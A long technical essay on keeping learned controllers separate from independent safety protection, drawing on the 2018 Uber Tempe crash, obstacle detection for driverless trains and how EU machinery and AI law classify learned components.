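step length = (speed of the fall ÷ ω) × e^(ωt)

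Here t is the time until the foot lands, and ω is 3.3 per second for a centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor. If a push moves the body at 0.5 metres per second, a foot that lands after 0.3 seconds must land 0.41 metres away. If the monitor takes another 0.3 seconds to detect that the learned controller has failed, the step grows to 1.1 metres, which is probably too long for a robot of average height. The backup must also find a clear place for the foot, so it needs much of the sensing and planning that made the original controller hard to certify.

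Many tasks don't require legs. Some makers put a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base, and if the base is wide and heavy enough to keep the robot upright without power, the robot can stop like a pallet truck. The arms and whatever they carry still need separate safeguards, but the learned software no longer has to keep the robot from falling on someone.

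## The 2018 Uber test-car crash and the disabled braking system

A car, like a pallet truck, is usually safe once it has stopped, so a separate emergency brake can back up a learned driving system. On 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with such a driving system killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90, had its own collision-avoidance system, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The main source on the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US.

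### From first detection to impact

At about 10 p.m. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road with a 45 mph speed limit, away from any crosswalk. Uber's system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It assigned each object to a class, then used the class and the object's earlier positions to predict its path. If the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It treated objects in the class "other" as stationary and did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

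| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
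| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | The human operator takes the wheel |

The car slowed somewhat before the impact only because it was approaching a planned right turn. The system reported no sensor or computer faults during the trip. In IEC 61508's terms, this was a systematic failure, because the designers had not accounted for a kind of pedestrian that Uber's operators routinely encountered and that their training covered.

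### The one-second delay

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk (the rate of change of deceleration) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. Afterwards, it braked up to the two limits if that would still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

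When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance required a deceleration of about 8.5 m/s², which was more than Uber's limit of 7 m/s² but less than the 9 m/s² that the brakes and road surface allowed. The jerk limit mattered as much as the delay, because at 5 m/s³ the deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to reach Uber's limit, and only 1.2 seconds remained. The table gives rough estimates based on the recorded speeds.

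| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 39 mph |
| Uber's limits, without the delay | About 32 mph |
| The same, with the jerk limit raised to 20 m/s³ | About 23 mph |
| Full braking at once | Close to zero |

### Volvo's system and the reasons for switching it off

The Volvo system, called City Safety, used its own radar and camera. It warned the driver of an impending collision and braked if the driver did not respond. It worked normally when a person drove the car. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Volvo gave Uber the access it needed to deactivate the system automatically, and both companies gave two reasons for doing so:

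- The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misinterpret the other's signals.
- Volvo had not designed the brake module to assign priority if City Safety and Uber's system both sent it braking commands.

Uber also told reporters that Volvo had designed the system for a human driver, as Streetsblog (2019) reported.

Other accounts emphasise ride comfort. In 2018 MIT Technology Review reported that Uber had disabled emergency braking to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior". The final NTSB report instead links false alarms to the one-second delay in Uber's own software. Business Insider spoke to seven current and former employees, who alleged that managers wanted to give Uber's new chief executive a pleasant demonstration ride. The technical reasons have better support, because both companies gave them to the investigators, but they don't rule out ride comfort as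 a motive.

After the crash, Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 of the simulations the car slowed enough for her to get out of its path, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo had a stake in this result, and its model assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. City Safety's stated speed range for pedestrians also ended at 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when the braking would have begun. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided some independent support by repeating the crash on a test track with the same model of car and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

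City Safety would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Its main advantages were that it would have braked hard without waiting and warned the operator more than a second earlier.

### The crash in the terms of IEC 61508

Cars have their own functional safety standard, ISO 26262, derived from IEC 61508. US federal standards did not require automatic emergency braking or set performance requirements for automated driving systems, so Uber did not violate them by switching off City Safety. IEC 61508's concepts still help explain what went wrong.

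The car was the equipment under control and Uber's software was the control system. When the software failed to avoid Herzberg, it placed a demand on whatever protection remained. Uber's own emergency braking was not independent protection, because it relied on the same object classes and predicted paths that were already wrong. City Safety had its own sensors and software, made by another company, but it shared the brakes with Uber's system, much as two protection layers in a process plant may share a valve.

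However, Volvo built City Safety to assist a human driver. It was not certified as a safety function for automated driving, so leaving it on would not have made the test car comply with IEC 61508. It failed in 3 of the 20 simulations, or 15%, which is more than the 10% that the process industry accepts from an ordinary control layer. The simulations were also all variations of a single accident. Other road hazards are hard to detect, a problem driverless trains also have.

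A modest layer can still be worth keeping. The operator looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time that the car was moving. If emergencies came at random and she handled all of those that occurred while she was watching, she would miss about one in three. Suppose that City Safety missed three in 20, independently of her:

combined failure probability = 0.34 × 0.15 ≈ 0.05

The risk reduction factor would rise from about 3 to about 20. These numbers are far too rough to use in a design, but they support the NTSB's conclusion that Uber increased the risk by deactivating City Safety without fully replacing its capabilities. Robohub similarly argues for using simple driver-assistance systems alongside a safety driver, because developers must expect prototypes to have serious failures.

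### False alarms and the pressure to remove protection

Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times before the crash, a total of 560,000 miles. If an emergency brake had stopped a car for no reason once every 1,000 miles, Uber's staff would have experienced 560 false stops on that route before the one fatal crash. Each false stop would have interrupted a test and jolted the people in the car, while they would have seen the brake's benefit only in an emergency.

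False stops can also injure people. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* points out that frequent hard braking is dangerous because other drivers follow too closely. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say whether false braking caused any of these.

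A SIL target covers only dangerous failures, so where unwanted braking is dangerous, designers have to set a separate limit for it. They can look for ways to meet both limits without switching the protection off. For example, the article suggests that a car should need more certainty before braking hard if another vehicle is close behind. The car could also brake gently while it checks a possible hazard. Braking at 3 m/s² for one second takes only about 7 mph off its speed, which most following drivers can cope with, and leaves less speed to lose if the hazard is real.

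### The operator as a fallback

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The contributing causes the NTSB listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency.

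People asked to watch a machine that usually works predictably become complacent. Research cited by the NTSB shows that people get worse at detecting failures as failures become rarer. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. According to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems (2024)*, she also believed an automatic braking system was active. One protective layer can thus weaken another, since people may watch less carefully if they think the car will stop by itself.

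Uber had made the task harder. Until autumn 2017, each car had one person to watch the road and another to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, who sometimes had to look away from the road to use a tablet. Supervisors rarely reviewed videos from the operator-facing camera, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones.

The software also alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to respond. An alert at the start of the one-second delay would have been better, but most people need about a second to recognise a hazard and reach the brake. As with the fired heater's alarm, the operator should not have been credited as protection without evidence that she could respond in time. In 2019 prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable, according to *What's my role? (2024)*, but their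 decision did not address whether the operator was an adequate layer of protection.

### What Uber changed and what NTSB recommended

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had made these changes:

- City Safety stayed on while Uber's system drove. Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and had worked with Volvo on priority between braking commands.
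- The software no longer delayed emergency braking, and it braked hard even if it could only reduce the speed of an impact. Uber raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.
- Each car carried two operators. A camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.

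The companies had therefore solved the radar and priority problems within nine months. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

The NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, require companies to submit safety assessments before testing automated cars on public roads, and that the agency evaluate them. Submission was voluntary at the time, and only 16 companies had submitted assessments, while California alone had issued 62 permits for testing with an operator in the car. The NTSB also asked Arizona to have experts approve each company's plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and urged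 other states to do the same. It told Uber to complete its safety management system. None of the recommendations specifically requires a company to keep a car's factory-fitted collision avoidance on.

### Giving the protective command priority

NTSB says only that the priority between Uber's system and City Safety now depends on the circumstances. A simpler rule for two systems that command the same brake is:

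applied deceleration = the larger of the two requested decelerations

The driving system can then add braking but cannot cancel the protective system's braking. The rule must also cover the accelerator, or the engine could work against the brakes.

| Driving system requests | Protective system requests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Full braking | Full braking, engine power cut |
| Gentle braking | Nothing | Gentle braking |
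| Full braking | Partial braking | Full braking |
| Nothing, because its computer has crashed | Nothing | A controlled stop |

Like the fired heater's minimum-fire command, this rule has to act downstream of the control system, so it belongs in the brake module. If the protective function has a SIL, designers must develop this part of the module to the same level. They should also prevent the driving system from releasing the brakes before the protective system withdraws its command.

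City Safety, a protective system designed for human drivers, brakes if the driver does not brake or steer away. If it cannot distinguish the driving system's steering from a person's, it might mistake a small automatic swerve for a driver's response and fail to brake. The interface therefore has to identify the source of each command.

The driving system also needs a signal that the protective system is braking. Otherwise, its speed control may treat the loss of speed as an error and request more power. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection (2022)* describes a design in which the emergency-braking controller commands the brake directly and signals to the speed controller which of three braking levels it has applied.

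The larger-request rule passes on false alarms from both systems. If each brakes hard for no reason once every 10,000 miles, the car will do so about once every 5,000. Hard braking also uses tyre grip that the car may need for steering, so it could prevent a swerve that would have avoided the collision. This is a good reason to allow some exceptions, but the protective system should base them on its own sensor data, because the driving system's plan to swerve may depend on the same wrong prediction that created the emergency. In Tempe, Uber's software planned to steer around Herzberg, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

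## Driverless trains and the hazards that signalling does not cover

Unlike Uber's test car, trains on many railways already have one system that drives and a separate system that brakes if the train goes too fast or too far. A learned function could therefore do much of the driving. But the protective system does not detect a person or a fallen tree on the track. Drivers watch for these, and a train without a driver needs another way to avoid hitting them.

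### Train operation and train protection

Fowler suggests that the movement of trains along a track can count as equipment under control. Automatic train operation (ATO) is then part of the control system. It makes the train accelerate, coast and brake to keep to the timetable and save energy. Automatic train protection (ATP) is a safety-related system, which railways normally build to SIL 4.

The standard ATP in Europe is the European Train Control System (ETCS). Trackside equipment gives the train a movement authority (permission to travel as far as a certain point) and the speed limits along the way. ETCS measures the train's speed and position and calculates where braking must begin. If the train is still going too fast when it reaches the place where braking must begin, ETCS applies the brakes, whatever ATO has commanded.

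The ERTMS Users Group, an association of European railways, classifies ATO as not safety-critical in its *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023). ATO may drive a train only where ETCS guarantees safe movement, and engineers must assign any safety requirement to ETCS or another safety system.

Suppose a neural network takes over the driving and commands full power towards a red signal. ETCS stops the train using the measured speed, the position and the movement authority, none of which comes from the network. Even if the network did this every day, the train could pass the signal only when ETCS or the brakes failed.

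ERTMS Users Group (2022) defines the core hazard for ETCS as exceeding the safe speed or distance "as advised to ETCS". ETCS can therefore enforce only the limits it has received, and those limits depend on correct data about the train. A learned function that estimated a freight train's braking power for ETCS would become part of the safety function.

### Driving errors that train protection does not catch

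*ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* applies its rule to trains with and without drivers, but includes the driverless requirements for information only. Foreste and Viacava (2025) examined whether the rule still holds without a driver in *Safety analysis for ATO functions*. They worked on a European research project whose specification assumed that the automatic driving module needed only Basic Integrity, the railway grade below SIL 1. Basic Integrity covers functions that may fail 10⁻⁵ times per hour or more often, so it begins at the limit IEC 61508 sets for undesignated control systems.

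In their analysis, a function qualifies for Basic Integrity only if independent barriers completely control the hazard it can cause. They concluded that ETCS provides such barriers against excessive speed and travel beyond the movement authority. They found no sufficient barrier for several other hazards, so they could not confirm the specification's assumption. The table gives some of their results.

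| Function of the driving module | Example of a hazard | Tolerable failures per hour | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start opening the doors | Doors open away from a platform | 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |
| Regulate power and braking | The train moves while passengers are boarding | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Request the holding brake | The train rolls away from a stop | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Check departure conditions | The train starts when it should not | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
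| Stop at the intended place | The doors do not line up with the platform | Above 10⁻⁴ | Basic Integrity |

A learned function could stop the train in the wrong place fairly often without much danger if the doors stayed shut. Foreste and Viacava propose that ATP check the train's alignment with the platform and block any doors outside it. More generally, they suggest adding independent barriers or having a separate safety-related module supervise the driving module's dangerous outputs. Either could allow the driving module to remain at Basic Integrity.

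Some driving errors could also weaken the protection. If a network held the brakes on while a heavy train descended a long slope, the brakes might overheat and then fail to stop the train when ETCS applied them. Many trains apply the emergency brake when the service brake is too weak, but Foreste and Viacava leave open whether this helps if overheating is what weakened it. Designers could measure the brake temperature and stop the train while the brakes still work.

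Wagons in a long freight train can also derail on a curve if the locomotives at the rear push much harder than those at the front pull. ATP can cut the power, but the safety team questioned whether any system would detect the excessive force and trigger the cut. Conventional automatic driving has difficulties with freight trains too. DB Cargo, the German rail freight company, reported that test drivers had to intervene in a trial because the automatic control of a heavily loaded train was deficient.

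Stopping is not always safe. Under current European rules, a train brakes if its driver does not acknowledge a passenger alarm within 10 seconds. Without a driver, the same rule could stop a burning train in a tunnel. The safety function for fire must instead bring the train to a station or rescue point, so it depends on traction as well as brakes.

### Who watches the track

Railways describe automation by grade, from GoA1 to GoA4.

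| Grade | Who or what drives | Staff on the train | Who or what checks for obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | A driver | Driver | The driver |
| GoA2 | ATO | Driver | The driver |
| GoA3 | ATO | Attendant | Restricted access to the track, or a detection system |
| GoA4 | ATO | Nobody able to operate the train | Restricted access to the track, or a detection system |

Driverless metros have run since the 1970s. According to *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026), which introduces tests for railway vision software, it is safe to assume their track is clear because fences and platform doors keep people off it. Honolulu has a fully automated line in service, and Washington and Los Angeles are considering full automation (Mcmurray, 2026, *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*). The Honolulu line runs on an elevated track.

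Most main lines are easier to enter, and level crossings let cars onto the track by design. This does not rule out learned driving at GoA2, because a driver still watches the track ahead. *Siemens Demonstrates the Nordic Region's First Automated Train Drive* (Siemens Mobility, 2026) describes a March 2026 demonstration of ATO with ETCS on a Finnish main line.

When a train has no driver, obstacle detection becomes a safety function. Suppose a neural network classifies the track as clear when somebody is standing on it. ETCS will not brake, because the train is within its speed limit and movement authority, and the train cannot steer around the person. Fowler observes that road and rail vehicles can move in fewer directions than aircraft, so luck usually prevents fewer of their accidents. Designers therefore cannot leave perception in the control system unless something else detects the person.

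CORDIS's *Improving autonomous object detection systems for trains*, a summary of an EU research project, points out that a train can avoid a collision only by stopping, so a useful detector needs a longer range than the stopping distance. Suppose a passenger train takes two seconds to detect an obstacle and apply its brakes, then slows by 0.8 metres per second every second. The formula for the warehouse robot's protective field, without its margin, gives these stopping distances:

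| Speed | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 10 m |
| 30 km/h | 60 m |
| 40 km/h | 99 m |
| 120 km/h | 760 m |
| 160 km/h | 1,320 m |

A human driver often cannot stop in time either, so requiring a detector to be perfect may be too strict. EU rules allow companies to justify a new system by comparing it with a similar existing one, which could be the driver. But Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, found few published measurements of how well drivers detect obstacles. They summarised the available data on reaction times and distances for different speeds, obstacle sizes and colour contrasts. Without more such data, it will be hard to prove that a detector is as good as a driver.

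### A risk assessment for driverless freight trains

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) calculates whether camera-based obstacle detection could be safe enough for freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. The hazard is that the detector reports no obstacle when there is one. The paper sets a limit of 10⁻⁷ such failures per hour, the upper end of the SIL 3 band, because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

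They conclude that a single learned channel cannot meet this target. Published results suggested that neither neural networks nor conventional image processing would miss fewer than 2% of obstacles, and the worked example assumes 4%. It also assumes that an obstacle or a degraded image occurs twice a day:

dangerous failures per hour = (2 ÷ 24) × 0.04 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻³

This is 33,000 times the target. The proposed design therefore combines two channels in a module. One uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. They have separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel does, and if both do, it uses the shorter distance. If the channels fail independently, the module misses an obstacle only when both miss it:

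0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016

At two occurrences a day, one module would fail about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. (The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which fits one occurrence a day.) This is still far above the target, so the complete system has three modules and brakes unless all three agree:

(2 ÷ 24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour

On these assumptions, the system is almost 300 times better than the target. Testing the finished system directly would be impractical, because showing with 95% confidence that it met the target at two occurrences a day would take about 2.5 million varied obstacles without a miss. The case for the design therefore depends on the error rate of each channel and on the channels being independent.

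Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical method for finding kinds of obstacle that the network overlooks. They sort obstacle images into classes that the network treats alike, then draw images at random from a large database until every class has appeared. They use a variant of the coupon collector's problem (how many random draws it takes to complete a set) to calculate how many further draws would probably reveal an overlooked class of a given frequency. If those draws reveal none, such a class is unlikely to exist. But this applies only to obstacles in the database, so if it contains no fallen power lines, more draws will not show that the network misses them.

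### Whether the two channels fail independently

To test whether the two channels are independent, Gleirscher and colleagues run both on the same images and identify the pixels essential to each decision. They then use a chi-squared test to check whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, engineers must retrain the network or change its structure.

This seems a doubtful test of whether two detectors make related errors. Two good detectors will both rely on the pixels that show the person, so the pixels they use should be related even if their errors are not. Two detectors could also use different parts of an image and both fail because the person is wearing dark clothes at dusk.

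Suppose that one scene in ten is hard, and that each channel misses 31% of obstacles in hard scenes and 1% in the others. Each still misses 4% overall. Even if the channels fail independently within each kind of scene, they are much more likely to miss the same obstacle than if they failed independently across all scenes.

| Design | Dangerous failures per hour, all scenes equally hard | Dangerous failures per hour, one scene in ten hard |
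|---|---|---|
| One channel | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module with two channels | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three modules | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

The three-module system now fails over 20,000 times as often as the original calculation predicts and misses the target by a factor of 74. Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to recognise severe conditions such as fog and snow, so that the train stops. A low sun or a partly hidden person may be harder to recognise. A more direct test would be to count how often both channels miss the same obstacle and compare the result with 0.0016. Radar and lidar, which Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding, would also help because they do not depend on visible light in the same way.

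Adding channels also increases false stops. If each of the six cameras supplies ten images a second, and each channel wrongly reports an obstacle in one image per million, the train will brake for no reason about every 4.6 hours. Designers can reduce false stops by requiring a channel to report an obstacle in several images in a row, but that lengthens the reaction time.

The existing railway standards do not provide a way to certify this design. According to Gleirscher and colleagues, under EN 50129, the European standard for railway signalling electronics, redundancy can address random hardware faults but not imperfect training. They propose using ANSI/UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, instead. The German research project safe.trAIn (2025) also found no railway safety standard for learned perception. The project assumes that only machine learning can detect obstacles well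 enough in open surroundings. If that is right, the conventional channel may miss far more than 4% of obstacles.

### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Recent trials have mostly taken place at low speed. *Results of automatically stabling* (2026), from the EU's rail research partnership Europe's Rail, describes a system for parking trains without a driver. In good daylight, its cameras consistently detected people at about 50 to 70 metres, and trains and buffer stops at 70 to 90 metres. The train stopped when a person was on or very near the track. When the perception system reported a fault, the train applied its full service brake and stayed still until conditions recovered.

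With the braking assumptions above, a detection range of 50 metres allows a speed of about 27 km/h, and 70 metres allows about 33 km/h. Both speeds are useful in a yard but far below those on a main line.

The German project AutomatedTrain went somewhat faster. Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026) reports that the partners presented the project in Berlin on 8 September 2026. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026) reports that a Siemens Mireo train ran without a driver at up to 40 km/h at a test centre and braked for obstacles. On the Stuttgart suburban network, a different detection system ran only in shadow mode, where engineers record the system's decisions but it does not control the train. The assessment company TÜV Süd reviewed the project's requirements and architecture, which is a much earlier step than certifying a detector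 for passenger service.

Siemens Mobility's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* describes AVVO, a separate safety platform on the Mireo that monitors the train's movement and brings it to a safe state after any malfunction. This follows the familiar division between control and protection. But if the only perception system misses a person while all its components are working, the platform has no malfunction to detect.

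Another project keeps a person in control. Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn's *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection for Train Operations* (2025) describes remotely controlled trains in depots, with learned obstacle detection as a support system. The learned function can stay outside the safety function if the operator can see the track well enough without its help. But as the Tempe crash showed, people may watch less carefully when they expect a machine to warn them.

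The largest planned test of driverless operation on an open network is in Copenhagen. *Siemens, Stadler Confirm €3B Copenhagen S-Bane GoA4 Train Deal* (Railway News, 2026) reports an agreement for 226 trains on the city's suburban railway, with full driverless operation planned for 2033.

### Recognising a dangerous output without learned perception

The railway cases suggest a test for any learned component, which is whether conventional technology can recognise every hazardous output from quantities it can measure. Engineers have to apply the test to each output, because the same component can pass for one hazard and fail for another.

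| Learned output | Measurement that reveals the danger | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Full power towards a red signal | Speed and position | ETCS applies the brakes |
| Doors open away from a platform | Position and speed | An interlock keeps the doors shut |
| Too much pushing from the rear of a freight train | Traction force of each locomotive | A monitor limits the power |
| Brakes held on down a long slope | Brake temperature | A monitor stops the train before the brakes fade |
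| "Track clear" when a person is ahead | None among the train's ordinary measurements | An independent way of detecting people |

For the first four outputs, engineers can write down a limit and compare a measurement with it. They cannot do this for the last output, because a "track clear" signal looks the same whether it is true or false. The protective system must itself detect a person on the track.

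The answer also depends on where the equipment operates. A warehouse robot's laser scanner can detect a leg a few metres away on a flat floor. A train at 120 km/h would need to detect a person more than 700 metres away and distinguish the track ahead from the platforms and bushes beside it. If a conventional sensor could do this reliably, designers could move the learned detector back into the control system and use it to slow the train early and avoid hard braking.

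The measurement must also come early enough for a safe response, as with the pressure vessel's monitor. ETCS meets this requirement because it starts braking far enough ahead of the danger point.

When a component fails the test, designers can sometimes change the railway instead of the detector. Fences and platform doors keep people away from the track, and a fixed radar at a level crossing can check a small, known area before the train receives permission to proceed. In a depot, designers can limit the train to 10 km/h, a speed at which it stops in about 10 metres. A conventional sensor is much more likely to detect a person at that distance, and ATP can enforce the speed limit without the learned detector.

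## What European law makes of the division

Engineers may leave a learned controller outside the safety-related system because conventional equipment catches its dangerous outputs. That does not settle whether the controller is a "safety component" under EU law. Under the Machinery Regulation, a safety component must perform a safety function. The AI Act also includes components whose failure endangers people, so it could cover a controller that nobody relies on for protection.

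### Self-evolving systems in the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers robots, presses and most other powered machines, but not cars or trains. Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves. For six categories with a higher risk, which the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists, they must use a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products. Two of the six concern machine learning:

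- Point 5 covers any separately sold safety component that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions".
- Point 6 covers machines with a built-in system of the same kind that has not been on sale separately. The notified body then assesses only that system.

The manufacturer can ask the notified body to examine the design, approve the company's quality assurance system or check an individual machine.

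The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and could increase that risk if it failed. Learned navigation on a warehouse robot like the MiR1200 is not a safety function, because the laser scanners and the safety PLC protect people. Driverless trucks are not in a listed category either, so the manufacturer may assess the truck without a notified body. The risk assessment must still cover the navigation software, including foreseeable hazards from intended changes in its behaviour during the truck's life.

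Scanners and safety PLCs are on a second, less strict list. Their makers may assess them without a notified body if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Following these European standards gives a presumption of legal compliance.

A learned system that detects people and stops the robot, like the one on Digit 5, performs a safety function. Whether it always needs assessment by a notified body depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which the regulation does not define. Cristal Standards (2025) asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after deployment, or also the far more common models that adapt during training and then stay fixed.

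The text gives some support to the narrow reading. Its rule on risk assessment refers to the "intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour during a machine's life, and a network with fixed weights does not evolve after sale. Lawmakers also replaced the wording of an earlier draft, which covered all AI systems that ensure safety functions. The purpose of the stricter list supports the wide reading. A high-risk category belongs there if, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or the methods for assessing a new technology are uncertain. Both can be true of a vision network with fixed weights.

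| Learned person detector | Wide reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps learning, sold separately or built in | Notified body | Notified body |
| Fixed weights, sold separately | Notified body | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover all the requirements |
| Fixed weights, built in by the robot's maker | Notified body | The maker may assess it |

The dispute therefore matters most to a company that trains its own detector and fixes the weights before selling the robot. On the narrow reading, nobody outside the company has to check the system that keeps the robot from hitting people, but a supplier selling the same network separately would probably need a notified body. Until a court or the Commission settles which reading is correct, using a notified body is the safer choice.

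A humanoid robot's learned balance controller is harder to classify. If the maker builds it into the robot, it is not a safety component under this regulation, because the term covers only components sold separately. But point 6 requires only a built-in system that ensures a safety function, and the balance controller arguably does this when it keeps the robot upright during a protective stop. If so, and if it also keeps learning in service, the maker would need a notified body to assess it.

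### A certified trip and the AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including rules on training data, documentation, risk management and cybersecurity. An AI component of a regulated product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the law on that product requires a third party to assess the product.

The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or "the failure or malfunctioning of which endangers" people's health and safety or property. The second part does not depend on what the manufacturer intended. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, give the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the AI is still a safety component if, given the appliance's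 design, the AI's failure could lead to carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion.

The vessel's learned controller resembles this example, except that a certified trip backs it up. Neither the 2024 definition nor the draft guidelines state whether the trip makes a difference.

There is a good case that the controller is still a safety component. The definition does not mention other protective systems. The European Commission describes endangerment as an increase in hazard, and its examples include AI that causes a product to enter an unsafe state. The controller arguably does this whenever it overheats the liquid and places a demand on the trip. A certified trip can also fail. If it fails on 1.1 × 10⁻³ of demands, as in the earlier calculation, about one controller failure in 900 bursts the vessel.

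The opposing case relies on other parts of the same draft. A merely theoretical possibility of failure is not enough, and the failure must endanger people or property "in the product context". For the vessel, that context includes the trip. The result for the gas appliance also depends on how the manufacturer designed the whole product, and the draft lists system architecture and the effects of failures as key evidence. An engineer could use the hazard analysis to show that a controller failure normally ends with the heater off and nobody hurt.

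This second argument seems better where the trip can handle every condition the controller can create. But the draft gives no probability below which a danger becomes theoretical, so it is unclear whether one in 900 is low enough. Japan's guidelines are clearer on this point because they expressly let a company take independent safety systems into account.

A safety component is still not high-risk if the second condition is not met. The pallet truck does not need third-party assessment, so its learned navigation is not high-risk, however dangerous a failure might be. A manually loaded injection-moulding machine is on the less strict list, and the Commission's draft treats products on that list as meeting the condition even if their makers follow harmonised standards instead of using a notified body. A learned motion controller could therefore be high-risk on the moulding machine and not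 on the truck, even if the designers separated it from the protection equally well on both. For the pressure vessel, the classification depends on the assessment that pressure equipment law requires.

The draft is not binding. Its general section, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) expects market surveillance authorities to start from the guidelines anyway. It also reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

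### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended both laws and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It kept both parts of the AI Act's definition and made three additions that matter here:

- A component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property.
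- Under Article 6(1a), AI is not a safety component if its only use is for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience.
- Under Article 6(1b), AI whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety is a safety component despite that exclusion.

These additions do not settle the status of the pressure controller. Its purpose is to run the heater efficiently, so it has no safety function, but Article 6(1b) leaves the same question about its failure as the 2024 text did. According to an introductory recital, the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk, which favours a narrow reading. However, the recital then explains only what a safety function is and does not mention independent protection. Article 6(1b) also omits property, so it is unclear how the law treats an optimising controller that could wreck an unmanned plant but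 hurt nobody. The Commission's draft guidelines predate the Omnibus and quote the old definition.

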